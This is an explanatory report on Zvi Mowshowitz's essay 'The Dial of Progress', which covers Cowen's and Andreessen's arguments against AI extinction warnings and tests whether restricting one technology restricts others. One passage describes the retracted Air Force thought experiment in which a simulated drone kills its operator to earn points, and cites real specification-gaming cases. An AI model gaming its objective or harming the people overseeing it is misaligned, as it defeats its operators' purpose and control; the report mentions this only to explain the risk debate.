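# Zvi Mowshowitz's "The Dial of Progress" and the idea that technology has a single dial

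## The 2023 essay and the arguments it set out to explain

"The Dial of Progress" is a June 2023 essay by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In it, he tries to explain why two thinkers he admires, the economist Tyler Cowen and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, had just made what he considered bizarrely poor arguments against people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI). He guessed that both men believe public debate can only encourage or discourage all technology together, as if society had a single dial for progress, so that any call to restrain AI is in effect a call for less progress in general.

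Mowshowitz writes Don't Worry About the Vase, a newsletter mostly about AI. He belongs to the rationalist community, a largely online movement concerned with clear reasoning and the dangers of advanced AI. Earlier, he played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and entered its Hall of Fame. He also worked at the trading firm Jane Street and ran MetaMed, a medical research company that closed in 2015.

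The essay came out in the middle of the month and was the last piece in a quick exchange. A week before, in *AI #15*, Mowshowitz (2023) told newsletter readers that he had written detailed replies to two posts by people he greatly respected, then deleted them because answering point by point was "completely missing the point". He promised his explanation for the following week.

### The statement on extinction risk

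The exchange began on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, released a one-sentence statement whose signers asked that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The leaders of Meta did not sign.

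The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives two reasons for being only one sentence long: experts found it hard to voice their worries about the most severe risks, and a public list would let everyone see how many others shared them. Mowshowitz also saw it as a way to answer people who kept claiming that nobody who builds AI believes in the danger. When Lakshya Jain wrote on 2 June that he generally heard about the danger only from people with no experience of engineering AI, Alyssa Vance could answer by pointing to the signatures.

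But the statement was so short that people could sign it and mean different things by it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it even though he believed that AI does not threaten human extinction. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explains that he took it to place AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war, a danger to take seriously without panic. He was surprised when the *New York Times* and the BBC put extinction in their headlines.

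### Cowen's column

Cowen teaches economics at George Mason University and writes for the blog Marginal Revolution. Within days, he responded in a Bloomberg Opinion column, *What the AI 'extinction' warning gets wrong*, and predicted that the statement would bring more backlash than agreement. He argues that the more people use the word "extinction", the likelier it becomes that the national security establishment takes charge of AI and sidelines the ordinary regulatory agencies. Security officials' job is to defeat foreign adversaries, and they doubt that anyone would police China or Russia under an international agreement. If they come to believe that AI can be enormously powerful, they will insist that American AI stay ahead. In his view, the warning therefore becomes "an argument for accelerating AI research, not slowing it down".

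This causal claim about Washington is the most substantial point in the column. It could be true, and anybody who fears AI should want to know whether it is, but it has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. On that question Cowen says only, in an aside, "and I do not", and gives no reasons. He also says he agrees about the need for American dominance, so he would partly welcome the outcome he warns the signers about.

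Cowen next considers the signers, many of whom are building AI. He expects an ordinary reader to ask why they don't stop if they are so worried. He says a person may stay in the field for fear that someone less responsible would take over, and he calls this reply perfectly legitimate. But he keeps the objection in his column because he thinks a side that has to explain itself is already losing. Mowshowitz thinks the builders' names were much of the statement's value, since they refuted the claim that only outsiders worry.

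Cowen also argues that the signers come from too few places. He finds them on the West Coast, with a cluster in Toronto, a few in Britain, and hardly any in the American Midwest or South. He asks where the community bankers and auto dealership owners are. He imagines a congressional chief of staff checking which states and House districts the signers come from and finding few. That reader might even take AI safety for a left-wing project, though Cowen says he doesn't believe it is one.

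This is partly right, since members of Congress care about their districts and a list without local names gives them little reason to act. But the organisers were trying to show that experts were worried, and a car dealer's signature isn't evidence of that.

Cowen also complains that the signers recommend nothing and attached no white paper or set of policies, perhaps because they could agree on nothing more. He suspects that scientists who saw a large asteroid approaching would have very specific recommendations for deflecting it. This is the closest he comes to an argument about the danger itself, since people who truly expected a catastrophe might be expected to have a plan. But he presents it as a point about the public, who may decide to ignore the experts until the experts have figured it out. Many proposals were circulating that week. *AI #15* quotes Yo Shavit urging people worried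 about extinction to join coalitions for legal liability, audits of AI models, reporting of the largest training runs and money for safety research. A statement that endorsed any of these would presumably have lost some signers.

Finally, he objects to the sentence grouping AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He argues that the United States is still unprepared for the next pandemic after more than a million American deaths from Covid, and he questions tying one's cause to "a political stinker". He adds that nuclear war is hardly a major political issue either. He doubts that the comparison will galvanise anyone, though he does not argue that it is false. He ends the column by predicting that AI safety slogans will soon appear on T-shirts.

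Nearly all of these objections concern how people will receive the statement. That is a legitimate subject for a column, since a true statement can be a political mistake, but Mowshowitz was baffled that the objections made poor sense even as advice. In *AI #15* he reports Cowen's verdict that the statement was a mistake from every point of view "except perhaps that of the accelerationist", meaning someone who wants AI and other technology to advance as fast as possible. He then wonders whether Cowen really thinks that extinction becomes more likely when the leading companies admit the risk, or that the organisers should have sought out car dealers in Republican districts. A reader of the essay later suggested that Cowen was quietly coaching the worried side to argue better. Someone, apparently Mowshowitz, replied that a coach would offer suggestions people could use.

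### Andreessen's essay

Marc Andreessen co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Technologists know him for his 2011 essay "Why Software Is Eating the World", which they consider prescient, according to Fortune (2023). On 6 June 2023, he published an essay of nearly 7,000 words on AI (Guzman, 2023).

Unlike Cowen, Andreessen (2023) addresses whether AI will kill everyone. He begins *Why AI Will Save the World* by defining AI as a computer program like any other, which takes input, processes it and produces output, and which people own and control. He argues that human intelligence has improved almost every part of life, so a technology that augments it will bring further improvements. He foresees a patient tutor for every child and an assistant for every scientist, and calls the spread of AI a moral obligation.

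His argument against the risk of extinction follows from the definition. He calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error", the mistake of ascribing to one kind of thing what belongs only to another. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive, but AI, he argues, is mathematics and code. It is not alive, so it has no more goals than a toaster does.

The people Andreessen is answering worry that AI could effectively pursue the wrong result, which does not require it to be alive. In a story then in the news, Colonel Tucker Hamilton of the US Air Force described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. The drone killed its operator because the operator sometimes forbade strikes and so kept it from earning points. Hamilton soon admitted that no such simulation had taken place and that he was describing a thought experiment. The story is therefore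 not evidence, but it illustrates the worry without assuming that the drone has feelings or a will to live. *AI #15*, which covers the affair at length, points to Victoria Krakovna's collection of real cases of "specification gaming", in which an AI system satisfies the letter of its instructions but defeats their purpose. Andreessen also includes human control in his definition of AI, although the two sides dispute whether people will keep control over much more capable systems.

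Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what would count against the fear of AI, what the testable hypothesis is, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. The 22-word statement on AI extinction risk doesn't answer these questions.

Much of the rest of Andreessen's essay explains why people are afraid. He calls the public mood a moral panic, a contagion of fear like those that greeted electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He concedes that a panic may contain a legitimate concern and that many technologies have had bad results, but he complains that hysteria makes the real concerns harder to deal with.

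He then sorts the people alarmed about AI into two groups, using terms that economists take from American Prohibition in the 1920s. "Baptists" are sincere reformers, like the devout opponents of alcohol. "Bootleggers" support the same rules because they stand to profit from them, as illegal sellers of alcohol did when legal sales were banned. In AI, he argues, the Baptists believe that the technology may end the world, and the Bootleggers are chief executives who want regulations that only large firms can meet, so that start-ups and free open-source software cannot compete. Andreessen holds that the Bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis to restrain the banks that were "too big to fail". He says those same banks then grew much larger.

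This argument deserves attention as a warning about regulation, and several of the executives who signed the statement ran companies that might gain from strict licensing. But it cannot show that the danger is unreal, since Andreessen himself says that Bootleggers exploit Baptists "even when the Baptists are right". He also writes that impugning people's motives isn't enough, and promises to weigh their arguments on the merits. His section on extinction does this for a few paragraphs, then returns to motives. He says that some researchers exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem more important, that others are paid to be alarmed, and that the movement as a whole has become an apocalyptic cult. A reader who discounts paid opinions would have to discount Andreessen's too, since, as Guzman notes, AI is core to many of the start-ups he invests in.

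On the other risks, he argues more like an economist. He says AI will not end employment, because higher productivity lowers prices, lower prices leave people money for other purchases, and the new demand creates jobs. He also says it will not concentrate wealth, because sellers profit most by selling to the whole world. He accepts that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, but says that existing law covers the misuse and that defenders should use AI as well.

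Andreessen's passage most relevant to Mowshowitz's theory responds to the fear that AI will spread harmful speech and falsehood. Writing about social media, he says the slippery slope is "not a fallacy, it's an inevitability". He argues that once any framework for restricting speech exists, agencies and activists demand ever more restrictions, and that the same people are now making these demands of AI. He is explicit that restrictions on speech do not stay narrow, but he does not claim in that passage that rules for AI would spread to power stations or housing.

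The greatest danger he names is that China might win the race for AI. He therefore argues that companies large and small should build as fast and aggressively as they can, and that open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers.

The two halves of the essay can be hard to reconcile. Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of Andreessen's text, noted that he calls AI tutors "infinitely compassionate" in the hopeful pages but insists that AI is only code when he discusses danger. A defender could say that the compassion is a figure of speech, but the pattern is what one would expect of a writer who picks each description to suit the point he is making at the time.

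### The puzzle and the proposed answer

Mowshowitz called Cowen and Andreessen excellent thinkers who want good things for humanity, and he explained why they would argue this way with what this report calls the one-dial theory. The theory holds that public debate and politics can move only a single setting, the dial of progress, which is how freely people may build, invent and trade without asking permission. They cannot move separate settings for separate technologies. If so, politics cannot deliver a narrow exception, a rule that guards against extinction from AI and leaves everything else free. Asking for one only helps to turn the whole dial down, which Mowshowitz labels "Boo Progress". Someone who believes this, and who thinks that civilisation will decline if the dial goes down, has a reason to shout "Yay Progress" in whatever words push the dial up most, and little reason to care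 whether each point is accurate.

Mowshowitz favours technological progress, though the essay is easy to misread as a critic's attack on its supporters. He says that if someone gave him the dial, he would "crank that sucker as high as it can go" on any practical margin, despite AI risk. He grants that such a dial "somewhat exists" in practice. But he objects to giving up accuracy for the sake of the dial, because he thinks that only carefully designed measures can keep AI from killing everyone, and that their details matter.

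Mowshowitz offers his theory as a conjecture about the two men's motives. Neither man confirms it in the texts Mowshowitz was answering, and he writes that if it is wrong, he wants to know what is really going on. He also offers cooperation between people who, in his view, all want more progress and want to survive.

The essay also names the economist Robin Hanson as an open supporter of the maximal Yay Progress position. Mowshowitz had at first written that Hanson expects human extinction, and Hanson objected in the comments. He wrote that he expects our descendants to change a great deal over the long run, but asked whether our ancestors of a million years ago are "extinct" just because we differ so much from them. Mowshowitz apologised for not asking him first and rewrote the passage. It now describes the replacement of biological humans by machines and presents "extinction" as Mowshowitz's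 own word.

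## How a single dial would link AI rules to everything else

### What the dial measures

Mowshowitz describes the position of the dial of progress as "the sum of little decisions" about what people may do without the consent of officials or anyone else who holds a veto. In his account, one setting covers AI, energy, housing and the rest of the economy. The essay opens with Isaac Asimov's line about the light of science, "to brighten it anywhere is to brighten it everywhere", and Mowshowitz extends the idea from research to building and trade.

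When the dial goes up, builders put up more housing, power plants supply more electricity, scientists make bolder discoveries and the economy grows. Mowshowitz acknowledges that more accidents also happen, people lose jobs, the gains may go to the wrong people, and life feels less safe and harder to follow. Something may also go horribly wrong. When the dial goes down, fewer people get hurt in the ways that rules prevent, and existing jobs and established interests are safer, but technology levels off. Inequality could move either way, since officials might redistribute wealth or an elite might tighten its grip. He adds that people living with a low setting may never know what they missed. This matters politically because reporters can interview the victims of a crash, but they have no identifiable victims to interview when a power station isn't built.

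The model depends on the assumption that requiring fewer permissions leads to more progress. A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter doubted this, arguing that technology changed American life most between 1910 and 1960, the era of the New Deal, strong trade unions and government projects such as the atomic bomb. A welfare state is not a permit system, so this history doesn't refute Mowshowitz, but it suggests that technology is also driven by public money and organisation, which the dial leaves out.

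### Why the theory rules out a narrow exception

Mowshowitz would much rather have many dials. A country could then build houses where people want to live, put up solar panels and speed up its ports, while holding back chemical weapons and gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. It could also hold back AI that risks human extinction. "Progress is no use if you are dead", he writes, so even an enthusiast for technology should want a narrow exception if one is available.

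According to the one-dial theory, an argument for AI rules also affects other fields. Suppose someone argues that a few extremely capable AI systems could kill everyone and therefore need special rules. The public misses the detail and hears "Boo Progress". Legislators respond to that sentiment with a rule that favours established companies and restricts what Mowshowitz calls "mundane utility", the everyday usefulness of AI, without guarding against the danger that prompted it. The caution also spreads to other fields, where the damage makes society less "sane", in his word, and therefore worse at handling AI.

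The essay says little about why listeners would lose the detail. One reader suggested from experience that people who like or dislike someone come to feel the same way about whatever that person likes, and that they struggle to judge an argument part by part when it is full of things they dislike. Another reader objected that people do make exceptions, since most want governments to regulate superweapons and don't see this as opposing progress. Someone replied that attitudes differ when a technology has ordinary uses as well as dangerous ones. If so, AI is a hard case for such an exception, because the public knows it mainly through its ordinary uses.

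In the August 2023 EconTalk podcast episode *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress*, Mowshowitz discussed a simpler version of the theory with Russ Roberts. In this version, talk of extinction risk is shallow because people assume that one must be either for technological progress or against it. But spillover could also happen without that confusion. Even if voters understood an AI rule perfectly and the rule worked, winning it could leave its backers stronger for the next fight over something else.

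Mowshowitz writes that believers in the dial are losing the overall battle and have therefore fixed on AI as their "last best hope no matter the risks". This would explain why they defend AI so fiercely, but it fits poorly with the fear that restricting AI would also restrict other technologies. If housing and energy already need permission at every step, a rule about AI can take away less freedom there. Most of the loss would then fall on AI itself, and an accelerationist who reasons this way is defending one technology with an argument that depends little on the dial. Whether restrictions spread from one technology to another is a question for historical evidence.

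### The Covid precedent

Mowshowitz's main example is the Covid pandemic. In his telling, one camp always wanted to do more ("Boo Covid"), another wanted to return to normal ("Yay Freedom"), and they fought over a single setting. Ideally, governments would have looked at each measure separately, weighed its downsides against the infections it prevented, and changed course as they learned more.

His best evidence is an exchange on 31 March 2020 between Cowen and Robin Hanson, his colleague at George Mason University. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Heterodoxy in an Emergency*, Hanson had been worrying about limited hospital capacity since mid-February, and had considered deliberately exposing particular people to the virus at particular times. He then developed a more specific plan called variolation, in which volunteers would take a very low dose of the virus and go into isolation.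 In *Variolation (+ Isolation) May Cut Covid19 Deaths 3-30X*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that differences in the natural dose were associated with a threefold difference in death rates for SARS and a fourteenfold difference for measles. Doctors in the 1700s had cut smallpox deaths by a factor of 10 to 30 by deliberately giving people small doses.

The plan depended on isolation. Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Cowen On Variolation* that officials know exactly whom to isolate after deliberate infections, whereas after accidental ones they have to guess who is contagious and waste most of their isolation effort on people who are not.

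Cowen, however, had used the name "Hansonian Netherlands" for an article about the weak Dutch lockdown. Hanson protested that he had never argued for letting the virus run wild. Cowen edited the post but stood by the comparison, saying that Hanson's alternative would amount to this in practice. He wrote that everything passes through "public choice", meaning the incentives of voters and politicians, and that Hanson would not be in charge. Hanson answered that he mainly wanted governments to *allow* small groups to do this, and asked whether merely granting that freedom would lead governments to let the pandemic run wild. Cowen replied that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent" and, when Hanson pressed him, confirmed that he meant yes.

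Three years before the AI statement, Cowen had judged a detailed proposal by the crude message he expected the public to take from it. That makes Mowshowitz's guess about him more plausible, though Cowen later denied it. But the exchange was only about Covid, and someone could expect the public to confuse two Covid policies without expecting it to confuse AI with housing.

Mowshowitz says the pandemic did not completely fit the single-dial model. Over time, policy became somewhat more sensible about masks, cleaning surfaces, meeting outdoors and high-risk activities such as singing. He credits the people who kept saying they supported the sensible version of a measure and opposed the dumb one. Without them, he thinks, officials would have had no incentive to choose the sensible version.

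A critic of the essay went further and blamed the elites for the single dial. In this account, the public could have understood that masks were scarce and that health workers needed them most, but officials assumed otherwise and said masks didn't work. They then reversed themselves with equal certainty, and by the end many people had stopped listening. The theory would then be partly self-fulfilling, because people who believe nuance is hopeless stop offering it, and the resulting debate confirms their belief.

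Mowshowitz also asks readers to imagine having strong evidence of a 50% chance that Covid would mutate into a threat to human survival unless the world suppressed it. In this scenario, most people don't believe the evidence or can't take in what it implies. Slightly harsher restrictions would barely change the odds. Only quick action, combining a bold research project with real suppression, would work, and no politician is considering this. Calling for more general caution would probably make matters worse. Mowshowitz asks what you should have done and answers only "Good question."

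The parallel with AI is uncomfortable both for people who warn about the danger and for people who want the dial turned up. Warnings that only turn the dial down may produce many rules and no protection, but turning it up would leave the 50% chance of catastrophe unchanged. Someone who accepted both the danger and the single dial would have to look for a third option.

### When a campaign for a narrow rule would pay

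The theory makes one claim about how badly politics carries out a precise request and another about how much damage the request does elsewhere. A small calculation shows how the two interact. The formula and numbers are this report's own illustration, and the units are arbitrary.

Let q be the chance that a campaign produces the rule as designed, and b the benefit of that rule. Otherwise the campaign produces a botched rule, which does harm h. Spillover, s, is a cost in either case, because the campaign itself turns the dial down. The campaign is worth running if

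q × b > (1 − q) × h + s

which is the same as saying that q must be greater than (h + s) ÷ (b + h).

| Benefit (b) | Harm of a botched rule (h) | Spillover (s) | Chance of success (q) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 10 | 25% |
| 100 | 20 | 40 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 10 | about 3% |

With modest spillover, a campaign for an ordinary safety rule breaks even if it succeeds a quarter of the time. If spillover is four times as large, the campaign has to succeed half the time. That is a demanding standard for legislation, so an accelerationist who expects heavy spillover has a reasonable case for opposing even rules that sound sensible.

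The last row is closer to the argument about extinction, where the benefit is survival. One reader of the essay objected that even people who believe in the dial should not shout "Yay Progress" about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. The reader expected AGI to transform the world within a decade or two whatever anyone said, and thought opposition would delay it only a little but make a good outcome more likely. In the table's terms, b is enormous and the costs are ordinary, so even a slim chance of getting the right rule justifies the attempt.

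Another commenter answered that many people don't expect AGI soon or don't think delay would improve it. For them b is small, and the first two rows are the relevant ones. The last row also doesn't apply to one version of the one-dial theory, whose believers, as Mowshowitz describes them, think a narrow exception is "impossible". That sets q at zero, so no benefit is large enough to justify a campaign. But "impossible" is a very strong claim. At a benefit of 1,000, it matters a great deal whether the chance of success is one in ten or one in a hundred, and we can't tell which it is from a general impression that politics is crude.

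### Where Mowshowitz stands

If there were only a single dial, Mowshowitz would turn it up, even though it includes AI. This is partly because he thinks a prosperous society, in which people have time to think and are not fighting each other, would make better decisions about dangerous technology. People inside companies and governments would feel freer to say that something was wrong. They would also have a future worth protecting, and he doubts that people will make sacrifices without one. He admits that in some possible worlds this choice gets everyone killed, or killed sooner, but says he would take the gamble.

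Mowshowitz would prefer two dials, one for AI capabilities and one for everything else. If the second were turned all the way up, he argues, there would be less pressure to keep the first so high. He is thinking of people such as Cowen and Andreessen, who would have less need to stake everything on AI if they could see progress in housing, energy and medicine.

One critic wrote that if Mowshowitz is right that humanity can't tell one kind of progress from another, perhaps it should turn the dial down instead, because nuclear weapons are already trouble enough and a species that can't make distinctions will eventually blow itself up. Mowshowitz's case for turning the dial up depends on prosperity improving people's judgement before technology outruns it. He gives reasons to hope that this will happen, but no evidence about the timing.

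Mowshowitz still refuses to use arguments as soldiers, that is, to make them because they help his side, whether or not they are sound. But he understands why someone who thinks detail gets lost anyway would be tempted to do so.

### The trades he offers

Mowshowitz writes that he and his opponents can each accuse the other of breaking faith. He sees them using nonsense to block efforts at survival, while they see him pushing the dial the wrong way even though he knows it exists. Since both sides want progress and want to live, he suggests that they bargain.

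Mowshowitz first wants a candid discussion of whether the theory is true and what would change anyone's mind. He argues that this is safe because most people will ignore such a nuanced conversation if the theory is true, and everyone needs a better explanation if it is false. This argument is a little too simple, because opponents can also read a public discussion, and a writer who admits to arguing for effect becomes less persuasive. One newsletter reader wondered whether single-dial thinkers would explain themselves even in private, and said they had never had such a conversation.

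Some people do discuss progress and safety openly. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Jason Crawford compare effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, with progress studies, which examines how technology and living standards advance. They note that both movements come from the same mixture of Californian technologists and economists and care about how to steer technology. They joke in the introduction that they hope Andreessen won't read the piece "and polarize everyone again". But Crawford was an easy partner for this discussion because he already thought that people who love progress should work on safety.

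Mowshowitz's next offer is quiet, targeted work. People worried about extinction would focus on persuading AI companies and key officials and avoid mass publicity. In return, accelerationists might support them privately. The theory allows for this because quiet work wouldn't send the public a blunt message. Mowshowitz mentions "secret congress", the idea that American legislators cooperate more readily on matters the public isn't watching, and says that Cowen has supported private technical efforts. But if quiet work led to a new permission rule, the victory could still strengthen the rule's backers. Private safety research would neither send that message nor strengthen those backers.

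He also suggests asking for equal investment in safety instead of a slowdown. Geoffrey Hinton had proposed that developers put about as much money or effort into making sure AI doesn't kill everyone as they put into making it more capable. Mowshowitz concedes that even Anthropic devotes a far smaller share of its resources to safety, but he doesn't find the proposal absurd. He says people already devote most of their resources to civilising one another, and he sees no reason to expect that civilising AI will be easier.

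The same offer draws on Crawford's "solutionism". In *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, from The Roots of Progress, Crawford tells readers who favour technology and are tempted to dismiss the warnings that safety is itself one of the achievements of progress. Early X-ray technicians worked without shielding, and many lost hands to radiation damage; the first cars had no seat belts. Engineers used to learn from such disasters, but they now test many products in advance, which he considers an improvement. He shares much of the accelerationists' suspicion, and says that excessive caution has stunted nuclear power and delayed medical treatments. As far back as the 1820s, a British critic wanted Parliament to limit railways to eight or nine miles an hour. Still, Crawford wants to reform this safety culture rather than abolish it.

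Crawford's political argument goes against the one-dial theory more directly. He says the public was ready to fear AI as soon as it saw AI working, so technologists who dismiss the risk lose credibility and the fear remains. If they offer no plan that lets development continue, governments will adopt someone else's plan. He contrasts nuclear power, where a demand for approval stalled progress for decades, with self-driving cars, which American regulators let developers introduce cautiously and gradually.

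This changes the calculation above, which assumed that without a campaign there would be no rule. If a botched rule is coming anyway, along with its spillover, staying silent means a loss of h + s, and a campaign with any chance of producing the better rule is worth running. An accelerationist therefore can't assume that silence keeps the dial where it is, though how far this applies depends on how likely the botched rule is.

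In the last trade, the two sides would work together in other fields. People worried about AI would put more effort into making sound arguments for housing, transport, energy, immigration, medicine and science, and for the everyday benefits of AI. Mowshowitz says he already tries to do this. Accelerationists would move their attention to the same causes. He notes that Cowen said in a lecture on Hayek that he was tired of talking about extinction risks, and suggests that someone in that position could politely decline to discuss them in public, which would spare everyone another round of bad arguments.

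A sympathetic reader pointed out that nobody can promise the other side there will be no mass movement against AI. Many specialists in extinction risk would prefer to avoid one, because such movements are hard to direct and political polarisation could make careful solutions harder to reach. But AI frightens people for many reasons, and a movement to shut it down may form whether the specialists want it or not. If they have promised to stay out, they can't steer it, and it may be less sensible as a result.

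Public opinion since then supports the reader's view. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites an NBC News poll in which American voters viewed AI less favourably, on net, than they did ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Their worries include lost jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, and the article argues that the frustration is more widespread than AI safety advocates seem to realise. Those advocates did not create most of this anger and could not promise to end it as part of a bargain. The reader thought they could more credibly offer things they controlled, such as grants for other kinds of technology and lobbying against regulations that everyone agrees are bad.

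## Whether restricting one technology restricts others

A critic of Mowshowitz's essay objected that countries have slowed particular technologies, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, without stopping technology in general. The critic thought these choices were separate from one another, though not always wise.

History mostly supports this. American utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, just as the first mass-market personal computers went on sale. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the researcher Michael Nielsen (2023) gives asbestos, the pesticide DDT and CFCs (the gases that damaged the ozone layer) as further examples. He thinks people are "quite good at deciding to give up dangerous technologies", even when very profitable industries depend on them.

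Countries also differ in which technologies they restrict. France gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear reactors, but French governments have repeatedly banned the growing of genetically modified maize. Nearly all the maize planted in the United States is genetically modified, but the country brought no new reactors into service between 1997 and 2015. If each country had a single setting for all technology, one of the two would be more permissive about both nuclear power and genetically modified maize.

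### A general drift towards permission

Believers in the dial can reasonably reply that they never predicted a halt. They can say that each victory for caution makes officials, courts and voters a little readier to demand permission in the next field, which slows progress somewhat in every field. Computing is then a poor counterexample, because programmers hardly needed permission in the first place. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter made a similar distinction, arguing that progress outside AI was largely a lost cause but that people could still make discoveries in "the world of bits" from a basement.

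In California, a restriction on public projects spread to private ones. The California Environmental Quality Act, passed in 1970, required public agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects. Two years later, the state's supreme court ruled that the law also covered private projects that needed a government permit. Many people had understood the law as a check on public works, but it now applied to private housing too, and neighbours could sue over an inadequate study. The restriction spread because a court interpreted the law's broad wording broadly, which did not require the public to confuse private housing with public works.

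But a drift towards permission doesn't show that one restriction causes another, because both may have the same cause. In another passage, the newsletter reader who wrote about basements describes a possible cause. People who have escaped poverty but don't feel secure have a lot to lose, so they come to dread anything unpredictable, from new technology to unsupervised children. If that is right, AI rules are a symptom of this dread, and defeating them wouldn't make housing any easier to build.

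A researcher would need an event that tightened the rules for one technology, in one place, for reasons peculiar to that technology, to separate the two explanations. The test is whether rules for unrelated technologies then tightened more there than in similar places without such an event. They should have if restrictions spill over from one technology to others, but not if a shared cause explains the pattern.

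Germany comes close to such a test. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, its government decided to close every German reactor, and the country went on building wind and solar power on a large scale. This is weak evidence against spillover, because opponents of nuclear power had wanted wind and solar to replace it. A better test would use a technology they had no reason to favour.

Mowshowitz holds a milder version of the theory than its name suggests. A reader pointed out that Cowen writes about immigration with nuance, which seems odd for someone who believes in a single dial. Mowshowitz answered that the theory doesn't require zero nuance, and that going too far on such an issue provokes a backlash against that issue "specifically and progress generally". In this version, every fight affects both its own issue and progress generally, and what matters is the size of the general effect,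 which is the spillover term in the earlier calculation of when a campaign is worthwhile.

### Housing, reactors and data centres

If the general effect were large, politicians who restrict AI should find it hard to loosen rules elsewhere. In 2025, California restricted AI and loosened its housing rules. In June, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a law that exempts many urban housing projects from the same 1970 environmental act. On 29 September he signed SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Less than two weeks later he signed SB 79, which overrides local zoning to allow taller apartment buildings near major public transport stops.

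State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53, which placed specific restrictions on AI, and SB 79, which reduced restrictions on building. The same legislature passed both within weeks. Under the one-dial theory, a politician who seeks both kinds of change should fail, so Wiener is close to a counterexample.

New York is similar. In June 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul directed the state's power authority to develop a new nuclear plant of at least one gigawatt. In December she signed the RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that resembles California's. The restriction spread from California to New York, but only within AI.

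These cases refute the claim that a narrow exception is "impossible", but they can't show how often one succeeds. California and New York are two states with unusual politics and severe housing shortages, and high rents gave their politicians a strong reason to loosen building rules whatever they thought about AI. The laws are also new, and California's environmental act looked modest at first but took decades to have its full effect on housing. SB 53 is harder to stretch in that way, and a court could hardly apply it to housing, because it covers developers of models trained with enormous amounts of computation and puts its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

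The best recent evidence for spillover comes from opposition to AI data centres. In December 2025, more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium on new data centres. In Maryland, landowners have fought the Piedmont Reliability Project, a proposed power line about 67 miles long that many of them see as serving data centres in Virginia. If people block a power line because they dislike AI, they also make it harder to deliver electricity to homes and factories.

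This opposition may not show that resistance to one technology spreads to others. The groups complained about electricity bills, water and pollution, and people fought power lines across their land long before chatbots existed. A data centre is also part of AI, unlike a housing estate, so opposing a data centre is partly opposing AI itself. Better evidence of spillover would be a county that fought a data centre and then tightened restrictions on solar farms or housing more than its neighbours did.

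Restricting one technology can also restrict others without any confusion among voters, because technologies depend on each other. AI uses electricity, and other industries use AI. A rule that slowed AI could delay a new drug if chemists depended on AI to find it, even if nobody became more suspicious of medicine. This is a reasonable argument for accelerationists to make, but it concerns the harm a particular rule would do, which a legislator can weigh without believing in the dial.

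### What polls can show

The theory also makes a claim about the public, so opinion polls should show some evidence of it. According to the Pew Research Center, the share of American adults in favour of more nuclear power plants rose from 43% in 2020 to 59% in 2025. Pew also found that the share who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in June 2025, when it surveyed 5,023 adults.

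If the public had a single attitude towards all technology, it would probably not become more favourable to nuclear power while becoming less favourable to AI. The two questions differ, since a person can worry about AI without wanting to restrict it. Still, public support for nuclear power, once the standard example of a technology that frightened people, recovered during several years of growing worry about AI.

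Averages can't show whether the same individuals tend to favour or oppose every technology. In August 2014, a Pew survey of 2,002 American adults found that 68% favoured more use of bioengineered fuel and 45% favoured more nuclear plants, but only 37% thought genetically modified food was safe to eat. People plainly distinguish between technologies, since even two uses of genetic engineering got very different answers. But these results are compatible with a single underlying attitude, because an enthusiast might approve of all three, a moderate only of the fuel, and a pessimist of none.

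One test of the theory is how many people favour both the fuel and the nuclear plants. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 31% of people would hold both (68% of 45%). If everyone's opinions followed a single ranking from pessimist to enthusiast, the figure would be 45%, since every supporter of nuclear power would also support the fuel. A result near 31% would count against the theory. A result near 45% would show that people have a general attitude to technology, but not that a campaign against one technology changes it. To test that, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after such a campaign, or show some of them a warning about AI and then ask everyone about housing and energy.

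### Freedom, control and self-fulfilling belief

Russ Roberts, the host of EconTalk, suggested to Mowshowitz that the real dial runs from control to freedom. This fits some of the evidence better, since it would explain why Andreessen's slippery-slope argument is about speech, which isn't a technology, and why people who resented lockdowns might also resent AI rules.

Freedom and progress can also move in opposite directions. If Cowen is right that security officials will take over AI and speed it up, AI will progress faster but people will have less freedom to build it. Likewise, a police force that adopts facial recognition accepts a new technology and gains more control over everyone else. People who value freedom and people who value progress would both oppose housing permit requirements, but they would disagree about police cameras.

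Wiener's record doesn't fit Roberts's version well either. SB 79 gives builders more freedom and SB 53 gives AI developers less, so he turned the control dial both ways. He may simply think advanced AI is more dangerous than apartment buildings.

Belief in the dial may also be partly self-fulfilling in AI policy, as it seemed to be during Covid. Mowshowitz complains that some opponents insist good rules are impossible "in order to make them so", and legislators' incentives could produce that result. If technology companies will fight any AI bill equally hard, its sponsor gains nothing by drafting it narrowly and may as well add provisions on jobs, copyright and children to attract other supporters. The resulting bill is broad and clumsy, which convinces the companies that they were right to fight it.

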